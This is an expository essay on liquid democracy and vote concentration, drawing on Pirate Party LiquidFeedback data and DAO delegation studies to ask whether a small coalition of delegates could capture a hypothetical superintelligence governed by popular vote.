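# Concentration of delegated votes in liquid democracy and the capture of a superintelligence

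## How liquid democracy works and what commanding a superintelligence with it would mean

Liquid democracy is a voting system in which each person either votes directly on an issue or delegates their vote to any other participant, and can take a delegated vote back. The person who gives a vote is the delegator, and the person who receives it is the delegate. Delegates may also pass on the votes they receive, so a vote can go through several people before it reaches someone who casts it (transitive delegation). That person's voting weight is the number of votes they cast, including their own.

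A German political party and several organisations that run blockchain projects have used liquid democracy, or something close to it, since 2010. A few of their delegates came to carry a large share of the votes. The same thing could happen, with far more at stake, if people one day built an AI system much more capable than themselves and made it obey a popular vote. If most citizens delegated their votes, a small group of delegates might end up controlling the AI.

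### Delegation, recall and override

Suppose three members of an association, A, B and C, have delegated their votes so that A's goes to B and B's goes to C. If only C votes on a motion, C casts three votes. If B also votes, B's direct vote stops the delegation to C, so B casts two votes (B's own and A's) and C casts one. A's vote moves from C to B without A doing anything, and it may now count for the other side.

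B's direct vote is an override, which suspends the delegation for that issue only. If B doesn't vote on the next motion, C has three votes again. A recall withdraws the delegation itself. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2025) describes how both work in LiquidFeedback, the best-known software for liquid democracy, which Nitsche helped to write. Delegators can recall a delegation if they lose confidence in the delegate, or override it if they only want a say on a particular issue. Overrides happen automatically, because having to cancel and renew a delegation for every direct vote would soon use up the labour that delegating saves.

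Delegations also differ in scope. A LiquidFeedback user can name one delegate for everything, another for a policy area and a third for a single issue, and the most specific choice applies. A might give B a general delegation, D everything on transport, and E one motion on bus fares. E then casts A's vote on bus fares, D on the new tram line, and B on the budget. A person can therefore hold hundreds of delegated votes in one policy area and none in another. Members usually set up the broader delegations before the issues exist, so they choose a delegate without knowing the questions. LiquidFeedback also counts delegated votes before the ballot, when members discuss drafts and decide which proposals are viable, so a delegate with many votes strongly influences what the others can vote on.

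The rules in *Votiverse* (2026), a design for a configurable voting platform, let a delegator recall a delegation at any time until voting closes, and the platform then recomputes all the weights. A recall after the close affects only the delegate's future votes and doesn't change the decision already made.

Chains can also form loops, as when A delegates to B, B to C, and C to A. Theorists have often considered this a defect because in many of their models a person either delegates or votes, so nobody in a loop of delegators votes. In *Cycles in Liquid Democracy*, Brill, Colley and colleagues (2026) attribute theorists' disagreement with practitioners to that assumption. Practitioners treat a delegation as a fallback that applies only when the delegator does not vote, so the first member of the loop to vote breaks it and collects the votes of those who stay away. In one of the paper's examples,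 the three people in a loop vote in 80, 30 and 20 per cent of elections. Their votes are lost only when all three are absent, about 11 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8). Without a delegate, the second person's vote would be lost in 70 per cent of elections.

Brill and colleagues also model voters who hold positions on a line of opinion and want their votes to end up with someone near them. They prove that under mild assumptions these voters form loops voluntarily, and that once nobody can do better by switching delegate, every connected group of delegating voters contains exactly one loop. Loops are mostly harmless, and even insure members against each other's absence, but they favour people with time to spare. If only one member of a loop reliably attends, that member regularly casts the votes of all the others.

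### Where the idea came from

The idea is much older than the software. In 1884 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed that parliamentary candidates be allowed to pass votes they had received to other candidates. Swierczek (2011), in *5 years of Liquid Democracy in Germany*, credited him with the idea of votes passing through several hands, but Behrens (2017), in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*, found only a single transfer in Dodgson's scheme, made by candidates and not by voters. Gordon Tullock suggested in 1967 that each voter either pick a representative, whose weight would equal the number of people picking them, or act as their own representative and vote "by wire". Two years later James C. Miller proposed that voters also be able to recall a proxy at any hour, and to vote in person on major issues while the proxy handled minor ones. Around 1995 Rob Lanphier proposed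 separate "stewards" for separate subjects and a direct vote that overrides the steward's. Transitive delegation seems to have come last, in a draft that the computer scientist Bryan Ford wrote in 2002. Behrens, Swierczek, Nitsche and Axel Kistner knew little of this history when they started work on LiquidFeedback in 2009. According to its developers, the program was first released in October of that year and first used in January 2010, by the Berlin branch of the Pirate Party.

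### The case for delegation

Advocates of liquid democracy start from the fact that people have little time to vote on everything. An online definition from 2007, which Swierczek reprints, describes a democracy of direct referendums and then adds, "since no one has time for this, you can delegate your votes". *Delegative Democracy Revisited* (Ford, 2014) argues that a direct democracy that expects everyone to attend every meeting shuts out people with jobs and children and leaves decisions to a vocal minority with time to spare. Elected assemblies spare people the meetings, but in Ford's view they let a small circle of insiders decide which candidates voters may choose between. If anyone can be a delegate, those insiders no longer control the choice of candidates.

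The second part of the case is about trust. Ford compares delegation to asking a friend for advice and voting accordingly, and most people can judge a friend better than a politician they know from advertisements. Delegates can also pass votes on to people they trust, so a vote can reach someone the original voter doesn't know. James Green-Armytage, who worked out a similar scheme in 2004, gave the example of a trade bill with several versions. Most voters don't know anyone who has read them all, but their delegates, or their delegates' delegates, might.

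Delegators can also withdraw their consent. If they dislike what a delegate does, they can override the delegate without waiting for an election. Hardt and Lopes, who had tried the system on Google's internal social network, wrote in 2015 that the ability to override "gives the control, fairness, and transparency of direct democracy". *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) repeats the passage.

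How much recall constrains delegates is less clear than that sentence suggests. Miller, who favoured recall, expected it to make representatives freer, because one who changed position and lost some supporters could stay on by finding others. The delegators who left would have their own votes back, but the delegate's weight might be as large as before. Valsangiacomo (2021), in *Political Representation in Liquid Democracy*, relies less on punishment and more on selection. Voters take trouble to find someone who already shares their aims and would act on them unprompted, and then need to do less monitoring. People probably do treat a trusted friend this way, but it also means that many delegators will not be watching when they ought to recall their votes. Valsangiacomo adds that public-spirited people are more likely to come forward where the system is free of corruption and the pay is properly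 balanced. That would be hard to achieve if the office carried a share in the command of a superintelligence.

### Orders to an obedient superintelligence

An obedient superintelligence is an AI system that is far more capable than people at almost every task and carries out orders issued through an agreed procedure. No superintelligence exists. The definition assumes that the hard technical problem of getting such a system to obey anyone has been solved, in order to isolate a political problem. If the procedure is a popular vote, the system would carry out an order that ten delegates passed with other people's votes just as faithfully as one that millions of people voted for directly.

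The designers of such an arrangement would have a strong reason to use delegation, because there would be more orders than citizens could study. Ford (2018), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, notes that the number of decisions tends to grow with the size of a community, and that pure direct democracy rarely works beyond tens or at most hundreds of people. A system able to act in medicine, defence, energy and law at the same time would need far more decisions. If it needed a hypothetical hundred a day, a citizen who spent ten minutes on each would have to study for nearly seventeen hours daily. Even ten decisions a day would take an hour and forty minutes.

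Citizens could also cut the load by voting on a few broad instructions and leaving the rest to the system's judgement, or by handing the daily orders to an elected council or a panel drawn by lot. All of these openly take most decisions away from citizens. Liquid democracy would be attractive because everyone keeps, at least on paper, the right to vote on every order. In practice, a citizen who studied two orders a day would leave the other ninety-eight to a delegate. Few citizens would override their delegates on any given order, so the leading delegates would nearly always vote with close to their full weight.

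Capture here means that a small group gains lasting command of the system against the wishes of the people whose votes it carries. Heavy voting weight alone is not capture. A delegate with a million contented delegators is doing what they want, and if they become discontented and leave before the next vote, the delegate's command does not last. The main risk is the decisive coalition, the smallest group of delegates with enough combined weight to win a vote. If it used a single victory to make the system ignore later recalls, it would have captured the system even if all its delegators left the next day.

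### Michels and the rule of a few

The suspicion that delegation leads to rule by a few is more than a century old. In 1911 Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist who studied the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), concluded that organisations come under the control of a small leadership however democratic their beginnings, which is his "iron law of oligarchy". *Oligarchy*, a selection from his book *Political Parties*, starts from the premise that democracy is inconceivable without organisation, since a class with demands needs a body to press them. According to the summary in *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, he then argues that ordinary members cannot run a large organisation from day to day and need full-time leaders with professional skills. In theory the members control these leaders through conferences, but for the leaders the organisation becomes an end in itself. The result, in Michels's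 words, is the domination "of the delegates over the delegators".

Michels's wording fits liquid democracy closely, but it should be applied with care because he was writing about party officials, who had offices, salaries and a staff. A delegate in liquid democracy need have none of these and can lose every delegated vote overnight. Still, Michels based his argument on the claim that most members have neither the time nor the knowledge to run things themselves, and advocates of delegation start from the same premise. The central question is therefore whether free delegation recreates oligarchy, or whether the freedom to withdraw a delegation is enough to keep delegates with many votes answerable. Michels's "iron law" is also not absolute. Sociologists in the 1950s thought they had found an exception in the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union whose internal politics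 remained democratic.

People discussing liquid democracy saw the danger early on. In a 2014 post, Ford reproduces an old forum comment with two imagined cases. In one, a new employee signs a tax form, a health insurance form and a proxy for the chief executive. In the other, Bill Gates offers free copies of Windows to the next million people who sign over their votes. By 2018 Ford was warning about "accidental dictators", using a professor in the Pirate Party as his example, and recommending that voters be allowed to split their votes among several delegates. Grossi and Nitsche think the worry is overstated. They argue that most analyses use a single snapshot of delegations and leave out how often people along a chain cast their own votes.

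The evidence for settling this is thin. It comes from the Pirate Party, from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs, bodies whose members vote on proposals recorded on a blockchain, usually in proportion to the tokens they hold), from experiments, and from mathematical models. Models are plentiful, but data is not. Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos, in *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, catalogue 38 papers, but they say that research suffers severely from a lack of real delegation data and cite only four studies that have any. Hall (2025), in *Liquid Democracy*, lists AI oversight among the system's current uses and vote concentration among its problems, but overseeing today's AI products is very different from commanding a superintelligence. Any conclusion about a superintelligence has to be inferred from these cases, and the stakes differ so much that it is uncertain even whether vote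 concentration would be a bigger or smaller problem. Citizens might watch their delegates far more closely than party members or token holders do, but ambitious people would also try much harder to collect their votes.

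## LiquidFeedback in the German Pirate Party

The German Pirate Party is the largest political organisation to have tried liquid democracy, and its copy of LiquidFeedback recorded day by day who voted and who delegated to whom. Activists founded the party in 2006 to campaign for internet freedom, and every member could vote at its conventions. Deseriis (2022), in *Is Liquid Democracy Compatible with Representative Democracy?*, describes how a 2009 campaign against internet censorship increased the membership tenfold and strained this arrangement. Liquid democracy seemed to let the party avoid choosing between conventions with thousands of participants and an assembly of elected delegates that would have shut out ordinary members.

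### Adoption in Berlin and in the federal party

The Berlin branch began testing LiquidFeedback on 4 January 2010 to prepare motions for a members' assembly. On 28 February that assembly wrote liquid democracy into the branch's statutes. The branch had hoped to make the results binding in time for the city's 2011 election, but the statutes made them only recommendations to the party's governing bodies. According to Swierczek, one of the developers, the branch thought it illegal to bind a party body to decisions made in the software. It could have created a new body that had its own powers and voted permanently online, but members would have needed to be able to check the votes, and therefore to know who had cast them.

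Many Berlin members did not want their names attached to their votes. LiquidFeedback has no secret ballot, as openDemocracy noted in introducing an interview with the developers, and Deseriis reports fears that party leaders or government agencies would use the records to profile members politically. The branch chose pseudonyms, and in June 2010 its members rejected a proposal to require real names. According to Swierczek, the branch gave up any reliable check on the votes and accepted this because the system was an experiment. A vote that commanded a superintelligence could hardly do without such a check, since whoever controlled the list of accounts could invent voters.

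The federal party followed on 16 May 2010, when its convention in Bingen decided to run LiquidFeedback as a non-binding opinion survey and to use it to prepare the next convention, which was to settle the party's programme. The platform opened on 13 August. In the roughly two months before the next convention, more than 3,000 members registered and worked through hundreds of issues. The convention then passed 28 of the initiatives that had succeeded online.

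The results were therefore only advisory, both in Berlin and nationally. Hall calls the national platform a "reference system", because members still decided policy on paper ballots, and reports that attempts to make its results binding had deadlocked over anonymity. The software itself did not prevent binding results. According to a post on the P2P Foundation's blog, its developers hold that an organisation may treat the results as binding if it wants to.

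LiquidFeedback's advice could still have considerable influence. Many of the motions that reached a convention had already been through it, and the people Deseriis interviewed agreed that these were better drafted than the rest. A delegate with many votes could therefore shape what the convention discussed, although the convention could always reject a motion. Delegates in command of an obedient superintelligence could turn delegated votes directly into action, which nobody in the Pirate Party could do.

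### Growth and the most powerful Pirate

The Pirates won 8.9 per cent of the vote in Berlin's 2011 election. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), who obtained the federal platform's complete data, find a strong rise in active users after the election. Over 2011 and 2012 the party entered four state parliaments, and its membership passed 30,000.

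Deseriis, drawing on a 2011 master's thesis by Sebastian Jabbusch, reports that the top five delegates cast about a third of all votes on the federal platform in 2010. Fewer members then voted directly, and in 2011 the leading delegates could cast up to half. Their share could rise without any new delegations. For example, if five delegates have 150 of 450 votes, they have a third, but if 150 direct voters then stop voting, the same 150 votes make up half.

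Martin Haase, a professor of linguistics at the University of Bamberg, had the most delegated votes. He held about 150 delegations, some for every issue and some for particular policy areas. Of the roughly 3,600 members registered in 2010 and 2011, only 673 had delegated their vote. If Haase's delegations all came from different people, more than a fifth of those who delegated had chosen him.

Haase never held party office. He told Deseriis that a leadership post was a full-time job, and that he wanted to stay a professor and take part in politics from his computer at home. His delegations let him introduce and support dozens of initiatives, and conventions approved some of them against the opinion of the chairman or the board. In March 2012, *Der Spiegel* profiled him under the headline "Web Platform Makes Professor Most Powerful Pirate", in an article Deseriis cites. The party leaders Michels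 described held full-time posts, but Haase's case suggests that one person can accumulate votes without holding a post.

The party's experience also offers some evidence that recall works. At least twice, Haase lost a significant number of delegations after taking unpopular decisions, but he remained the leading delegate, much as Miller had expected of proxies who lost some supporters. Deseriis adds that delegates with many votes often redistributed them by issue or subject, so one person's weight could vary a good deal from vote to vote.

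### The quarrel over super-voters

Some members objected that delegates like Haase had power without having stood for office. Andreas Popp, a member of the party's board, asked why people whom members trusted so much were not on the board. Martin Delius, a member of Berlin's state parliament who coordinated the federal introduction of LiquidFeedback, recalled that opponents saw him and Haase as "a shadow cabinet", although neither had ever belonged to the board. Members who distrusted their elected leaders were just as distrustful of the leaders who had emerged online.

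The dispute over names was part of the same quarrel. Haase himself recognized that members of parliament have to act in the open and private citizens have a right to privacy, but that a party member who votes in LiquidFeedback may act in both roles on the same day. If delegates vote under pseudonyms, delegators will find it harder to decide whom to trust and whom to blame. But publishing everything also exposes the delegators, and Deseriis notes that parliaments often keep ballots on internal appointments secret to prevent intimidation and vote buying. If control of a superintelligence were at stake, people would have far more reason to bribe or threaten delegators whose choice of delegate was public.

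Activity fell after the party's 2011 programme convention. Kling and colleagues count users as inactive after 180 days without a login, and their curve drops sharply about 180 days after the convention, so many users must have last logged in around the time it was held. They connect the decline with the debate that followed, in which members questioned whether a system with super-voters was democratic. The timing would also fit if members, who had used the platform to prepare for the convention, had less reason to return once it was over. Deseriis suggests that participation may have fallen because the federal party did not make the results binding. Binding votes on a superintelligence might avoid that kind of apathy, at least on the more dramatic orders.

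Supporters in Berlin wanted LiquidFeedback's results to be binding, so they proposed a permanent online general meeting that would run on the software and replace the federal convention. Most of the board refused to use LiquidFeedback, and the Bavarian branch feared that the Berlin Pirates, who knew the system much better, would use it to take over the party. The Bavarians blocked the proposal at the Neumarkt convention in May 2013. The party failed to enter the federal parliament later that year and eventually shut LiquidFeedback down. Deseriis attributes the shutdown to the clash between elected leaders and delegates chosen online, and argues that liquid democracy is compatible with a representative system only if its results are advisory.

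Both camps feared that a small group would take command. Berlin's supporters of the software thought delegation would prevent this, while the Bavarians thought it would cause it. The votes provide some evidence about which camp was right.

### Who held the votes

Kling and colleagues had daily copies of the federal database from 13 August 2010 to 25 November 2013. The data cover 13,836 registered users, 499,009 votes on 6,517 initiatives, and 14,964 delegations. The initiatives were grouped into 3,565 issues in 22 policy areas, and several could compete within one issue, such as subsidies for wind turbines against subsidies for solar fields.

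Participation was uneven. Only 3,658 users voted more than ten times in over three years, and 54 voted more than a thousand times. Initiatives received about 77 votes on average (499,009 ÷ 6,517). The paper calls these "single votes", which suggests that people cast them directly. If so, a delegate with a hundred delegations could outweigh all the direct voters on a typical initiative combined.

Voting weight roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 1.38, so the number of voters with a given weight was inversely proportional to that weight raised to the power 1.38. If the fit were exact, one voter would have ten votes for every 24 with a single vote (10^1.38 ≈ 24), and one would have a hundred for every 575. With an exponent of 3, the first ratio would be one to 1,000. When the exponent is as low as 1.38, a handful of people can hold a large part of the total. Only 38 voters ever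 had more than 100 delegations.

Delegates also voted more often. The median user voted 8 times. The median was 42 among users who had delegated at least once and 64 among those who had received a delegation. A delegate's weight has an effect only if the delegate votes, so regular voting made the concentration matter more.

Kling and colleagues found that delegations became more concentrated over the life of the platform, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone receives the same number and approaches 1 if one person receives them all. The share of delegations that ran in both directions fell, although this measure partly reflects the rules, which let members delegate to each other only in different areas or on different issues. Two people connected to the same member by delegation also became less likely to be connected to each other. The network at first looked something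 like groups of friends who looked after each other's votes, and later more like a set of hubs, with many ordinary members attached to a few super-voters who did not delegate back. Researchers have since proposed models of how delegations become concentrated, including preferential attachment, in which people with many delegations are more likely to get the next one.

It is less clear what delegators were looking for. Kling and colleagues found that before one user delegated to another, the two had agreed on 61 per cent of the initiatives they both voted on, compared with 51 per cent for random pairs of users. The researchers concluded that people did not choose delegates mainly for shared political views, and that delegates acted with considerable independence.

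The delegators in this sample gave their votes to people with whom they had disagreed on nearly four votes in ten. This is a problem for anyone who, like Valsangiacomo, relies on voters choosing delegates who already share their aims. The comparison may understate agreement on the subjects that mattered to the delegators, since a member who trusts someone on copyright may not care what that person thinks about energy. Even so, a delegator who went by past agreement alone could not have expected the delegate to represent them closely.

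### Potential and exercised power

The number of votes a delegate holds is a poor measure of their influence. Kling and colleagues illustrate this with three delegates who hold 5, 4 and 1 votes. If a proposal needs more than half of the ten votes, the delegate with 5 votes can't pass it alone but can pass it with either of the others. The delegate with 4 votes therefore has as much influence as the delegate with 1.

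The same three delegates illustrate the difference between potential and exercised power. Suppose the delegate with 4 votes chooses yes and the delegate with 1 chooses no. The delegate with 5 then decides the outcome, because a yes makes the result 9 to 1 and a no makes it 4 to 6. Kling and colleagues count this as potential power, whichever way the delegate votes. To measure exercised power, they compare the results with and without the delegate's votes. Without the delegate with 5, the proposal passes by 4 to 1, so that delegate exercises power only by voting no, which reverses the result.

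The other two delegates can vote in four ways, and the delegate with 5 can decide the outcome in three of them. Each of the others can decide it in one of the four combinations they face. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, is based on this kind of count. The Shapley index, the other standard measure, is based on how often each voter turns a coalition from losing to winning when voters join it one after another. Both can be calculated without any record of how people actually vote.

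Kling and colleagues used the party's records to compare such indices with actual votes. A delegate's potential power, meaning the number of ballots they could decide, grew roughly in proportion to the votes they held. Both standard indices underestimated this power because they assume that support and opposition are equally likely, whereas the average user approved 71 per cent of initiatives. That rate was near the two thirds of the vote that proposals typically needed, so many results were close enough for a block of delegated votes to decide them.

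The paper therefore tests three new indices on the voting history. Lower numbers in the table mean better predictions of potential power.

| Index | Assumption about how people vote | Squared error | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | Independently, with yes and no equally likely | 1.320 | 297.9 |
| Shapley | With a shared leaning on each proposal, which is as likely to be for as against | 0.903 | 78.6 |
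| Beta | Independently, with a bias towards yes | 2.220 | 227.8 |
| Regression | Independently, with a bias towards yes that grows with weight | 2.266 | 232.0 |
| Beta2 | With a shared leaning on each proposal, usually towards yes | 0.627 | 76.6 |

The two indices that assume voters share a leaning did best on both measures, meaning that Pirates tended to like or dislike the same proposals. This makes it harder to tell whether super-voters held back from using their power.

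### Did super-voters hold back?

Kling and colleagues conclude that super-voters used their power "wisely", and two findings support this. Without the delegated votes, 84.9 per cent of results would have stayed the same. Exercised power also grew more slowly than potential power as delegates gained weight. The ratio of exercised to potential power averaged 0.34, so delegates reversed the result in only about a third of the cases in which they could have decided it.

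The first figure offers only limited reassurance. Delegation changed the other 15.1 per cent of results, which would be nearly a thousand if that share applies to all 6,517 initiatives. Many of the unchanged results will have been so lopsided that no delegate could have affected them. The subtraction also assumes that people who delegated would otherwise not have voted, but some of them surely would have, and nobody knows how.

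When a delegate can decide a vote, one choice confirms the result the others would have reached and the other reverses it, so a delegate who tossed a coin would reverse half of these results. Actual delegates reversed about a third (a ratio of 0.34), a small enough difference that something other than self-restraint could explain it.

Shared opinions might explain it just as well. Suppose that 100 other votes split 65 to 35 in favour of a proposal that needs a simple majority. A delegate with 2 votes can't affect the result, but a delegate with 40 can defeat the proposal. If the heavy delegate is as likely to favour it as anyone else, they will vote against it only 35 per cent of the time. Delegates with little weight can decide only close votes, where they are about as likely to reverse the result as to confirm it. Heavier delegates can also decide votes in which most people agree, but they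 will usually agree with the majority. Exercised power would then grow more slowly than potential power even if every delegate voted sincerely, with no thought of restraint.

Kling and colleagues found one result that shared opinion alone does not explain. Before they received many delegations, future super-voters approved proposals about as often as other users did, but afterwards they approved more. The fitted probability of a yes vote was 0.69 for a user with one vote and 0.76 for a user with a hundred. The researchers suggest that heavy delegates felt social pressure not to defeat a proposal single-handedly. This is plausible, but the change is small, and a delegate who becomes more willing to approve proposals does not necessarily represent anyone better.

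The same pattern affected the platform as a whole. Users became more critical with experience, and approval in their direct votes fell from about 80 per cent to below 50 per cent. When Kling and colleagues included the votes that delegates had cast on users' behalf, approval settled at about 70 per cent. They see this as a stabilising effect, because hardly any proposal would have reached two thirds if experienced voters had decided alone. A sceptic could use the same numbers to argue that delegates passed proposals that the members who voted most often would have rejected.

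The paper gives three reasons for the restraint it finds: members chose their delegates responsibly, all votes were public, and delegates could lose their power at once through recall. It does not test any of them separately. The first is hard to reconcile with the modest agreement between delegators and delegates. The other two are more convincing but depend on delegators paying attention. Kling and colleagues write that there is "no reason to assume that this behaviour is stable", and they designed their new index to predict potential power because they were concerned about its abuse.

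For a superintelligence, that warning matters more than the reassuring averages. Super-voters in the Pirate Party had little to gain from forcing a result through, since a convention could overturn it and their delegators could withdraw their votes before the next ballot. A coalition trying to capture a superintelligence would need to use its potential power only once. Behaving well on earlier ballots might help it by giving delegators less reason to watch.

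### Influence outside the ballot

Voting records don't capture all of a delegate's influence. Delegated votes also helped determine which drafts reached a ballot, and Deseriis reports that the backing of delegates with many votes was critical at that stage. If Haase disliked a draft, it might never have reached a ballot, and a proposal that its author expected him to dislike might never have been written. Neither case would appear in Kling and colleagues' figures for exercised power. The proposals that did reach a vote would tend to be ones the leading delegates could accept, which would make those delegates look agreeable.

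The data also doesn't show private deals. If two delegates agreed to support each other's initiatives, the data would show only that both often voted yes. The direction of influence is uncertain too. Decisions on the platform were open to all users, so when a super-voter and the majority agreed, some of the majority may have been following the super-voter. In September 2026 Interaktive Demokratie, the developers' association, announced a preprint by Nitsche that starts from a related point, which is that the effects of liquid democracy depend partly on how delegation fits into the way people form opinions before a decision.

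Kling and colleagues also excluded the 38 voters with more than 100 delegations from their charts because there were too few of them for reliable statistics. These voters matter most here. The finding that exercised power lagged behind potential power therefore comes mainly from delegates of middling weight. Haase, with about 150 delegations, was probably among the 38.

### The developers' defence and the Bavarian fork

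The developers answered the critics in July 2012. In *Transitive Delegations in LiquidFeedback*, Swierczek (2012) concedes that a few delegates may outvote many people who vote directly, and calls this a desired effect. Swierczek argues that members who lack the time or knowledge to vote on everything have the same right to be counted as other members, so their votes must have equal weight. The developers later used similar reasoning against caps. Swierczek also argues that delegation chains spare people from picking a final decision-maker, who would probably be a prominent politician.

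He relies on recall to limit the danger of concentration. Anyone in a chain can break it, which can take many votes from the final delegate at once. If 40 people delegate to a local organiser and the organiser delegates to Haase, the organiser can remove 41 votes from him by changing one setting. Each of the 40 can remove only their own vote, unless others have delegated to them in turn. A chain gives most of the power of recall to the people in the middle. That works well if they are alert and independent. If they are the final delegate's friends or allies, the 40 have to act one by one, and they may not have noticed where their votes ended up.

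Swierczek is right that a delegator's vote should count as much as anyone else's. But his critics were worried that Haase had far more influence than other members, and counting every vote equally does not change that.

The Bavarian branch preferred to change the software. On 5 November 2012 it began to use Pirate Feedback, a fork of LiquidFeedback (a separate version that other programmers had developed from the same code). According to Piratenwiki's *Pirate Feedback*, the main difference is that "preference delegation" replaces chain delegation. Members rank several delegates, so they have a substitute if their first choice doesn't vote and don't need to rely on that person to pass the vote on. Austria's Pirate Party adopted every change in the fork except this one.

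If members ranked their delegates, no vote would reach someone its owner had never considered. Ranking would also take away the organiser's power to move forty votes at once, whether that power helps or harms. But hundreds of members could still rank the same well-known person first, and more might do so without local organisers to rely on. Kling and colleagues studied only the federal platform, so their data cannot show whether votes were less concentrated in Bavaria.

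## Delegates in blockchain organisations

The Pirate Party's online votes were advisory, but in many DAOs, programs on the blockchain (smart contracts) can carry out a proposal once it passes. DAO members govern financial software and often a large treasury. Their delegates are therefore closer than Martin Haase was to the position of someone who commands a machine through delegated votes. The comparison has one large flaw, which is that most DAOs allocate votes by the number of tokens held instead of giving each person one vote.

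### How token holders vote and delegate

A governance token is a tradable asset that usually carries one vote. Someone who owns 5,000 tokens has 5,000 votes and can buy more. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 DAOs on Ethereum, a large blockchain, chosen because they were active and had the biggest treasuries. In 36 of them, holders have to register before they can vote.

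Token holders often register by naming a delegate. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) describes this process in Compound, a lending service where only delegated tokens count in votes. Holders who want to cast their own votes name themselves as delegates. Holders must delegate all or none of the tokens at an address (a blockchain account), but they can have several addresses.

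Delegation in DAOs is also simpler than in LiquidFeedback because it is not transitive. A DAO delegate can become a super-voter only by attracting delegators directly, so replacing chains with ranked delegates, as the Bavarian Pirates did, would not reduce that kind of concentration.

Delegators can recall their votes at any time, but Compound's contract, which many DAOs have copied, counts the votes each address had when voting on a proposal opened. A delegator who learns during the vote that their delegate disagrees with them can recall their votes before the next proposal but can't override the delegate on the current one.

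Pahari and colleagues found that in the 36 DAOs that require registration, holders had registered an average of only 21 per cent of the tokens eligible to vote. Many of the rest were on exchanges, which hold tokens for their customers, or in lending programs that have no way to register. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, these exchanges and lending programs held more tokens than were registered to vote.

### Unequal ownership and popular delegates

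Suppose a DAO has 100 tokens. If one investor, X, owns 60 and forty other people own one each, X has 60 per cent of the votes. If a hundred people own one token each and 59 of them delegate to another member, Y, then Y also has 60 per cent. If each person had one vote regardless of tokens, X would have only one vote in 41, while Y would still have 60 in 100. The 59 people can also withdraw their delegations from Y, whereas nobody can recall the votes that X owns.

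Votes in a blockchain organisation can be concentrated because many holders delegate to the same few people, or because a few people own most of the tokens. Only the first kind of concentration would carry over to a popular vote on orders to a superintelligence, and many published figures mix the two. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* reports that 50 of Compound's 4,186 accounts with voting rights hold 99.23 per cent of all delegated tokens. An investor who owns a million tokens and names themselves as delegate adds a million to the delegated total, so the figure doesn't show how much of the concentration comes from small holders choosing the same delegates.

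Pahari and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of delegation from that of token ownership. In 39 of their 48 DAOs, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power. They then compared the ten largest delegated voters with the ten largest direct voters. In a fifth of the DAOs, the delegated group's share was larger by more than 5 per cent, and in Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the gap was 19.5 per cent. In about 40 per cent of the DAOs that allow delegation, there was hardly any gap. Delegation usually increased concentration somewhat, but a few holders would have controlled most of these DAOs without it.

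The one exception was 0x, where delegation made voting power less concentrated. It is also the only DAO in the sample that lets a holder split one address's votes among several delegates, which Ford recommended to prevent accidental dictators. Splitting may be the reason for the difference, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

Large owners at least lose money if they damage the DAO. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* models a large holder, or "whale", who can gain privately from a proposal that hurts everyone else but whose tokens then lose value. Data from 570 DAOs fit the model fairly well. When voting power was one standard deviation more concentrated, weekly growth in the money deposited with a DAO was 3.9 percentage points lower. Growth was slowest where the whale held a medium-sized share, which was enough to swing votes cheaply but too small for the whale to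 bear most of the loss.

A delegate can have even less at stake than that whale, because delegated votes don't expose the delegate to any of the loss. Research on Uniswap, a token exchange, found that delegations went disproportionately to people with few votes of their own and to those connected with major venture capital firms. Delegates who controlled a superintelligence would have to live with its actions like everyone else, but they might gain far more from ordering it to serve their own interests than any whale could.

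### Low participation

The broadest study of delegation in DAOs, *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024), covers 18 DAOs on Ethereum with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, holders had delegated 17 per cent of the tokens to someone else, and the most popular delegates had received a large part of these.

*What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, Hall's shorter account of the same study, gives the period as 2021 to 2023. It reports that people with medium to small holdings delegated most often. People who already voted regularly were also more likely to delegate, so delegation did less than its advocates hope to bring in people who would otherwise stay away. On average, delegates voted on only 33 per cent of proposals, leaving the people who chose them unrepresented on the rest.

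That average includes many delegates with hardly any votes. Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022) found in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* that delegates with more tokens tended to vote more often. One exception was Uniswap's second-largest delegate, which had almost 12.8 million tokens, worth more than 13 million dollars in March 2022, and had never voted. All of these tokens came from a single address, so the delegate may have been an owner using two accounts.

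*Liquid democracy in the wild*, a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Hall, concludes that the most basic obstacle to liquid democracy is low participation, whereas theorists have mostly worried that people would delegate too much and to too few. The firm has an interest in the subject, since Hall advises its research team and a16z's addresses are among the most popular delegates in Compound and Uniswap. But the figures support the conclusion. 83 per cent of tokens are not delegated to anyone else and most delegates miss most votes, so over-delegation can't be the main problem in these DAOs.

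Low participation also explains much of the apparent power of super-voters. Hall notes that even the most powerful delegates tend to hold a fairly small fraction of the tokens in circulation, and that they cast a large share of the votes mainly because so many tokens aren't used to vote. A delegate with 3 per cent of all tokens casts 30 per cent of the votes if only a tenth of all tokens are used. In Compound, an extreme case, three voters were enough on average for a majority of the votes cast, according to earlier research that Pahari and colleagues cite. The Pirate Party's leading delegates gained in the same way when other members stopped voting.

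A remedy therefore has to address turnout as well as delegation. A cap might bring the delegate in the example down from 3 per cent to 2, but doubling turnout would halve the delegate's share of the votes cast without removing any of their votes. The risk of capture remains either way, because a coalition that wants to pass an order benefits just as much from people who don't vote as from people who delegate to it.

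Absent voters can return to vote if someone warns them in time. Indexed Finance, a DAO that manages investment funds, nearly lost its treasury to a malicious proposal that few members had noticed. A prominent member warned the others, and many holders voted against the proposal at the last minute. Such a warning takes time to work, and citizens facing a hundred orders a day would have very little.

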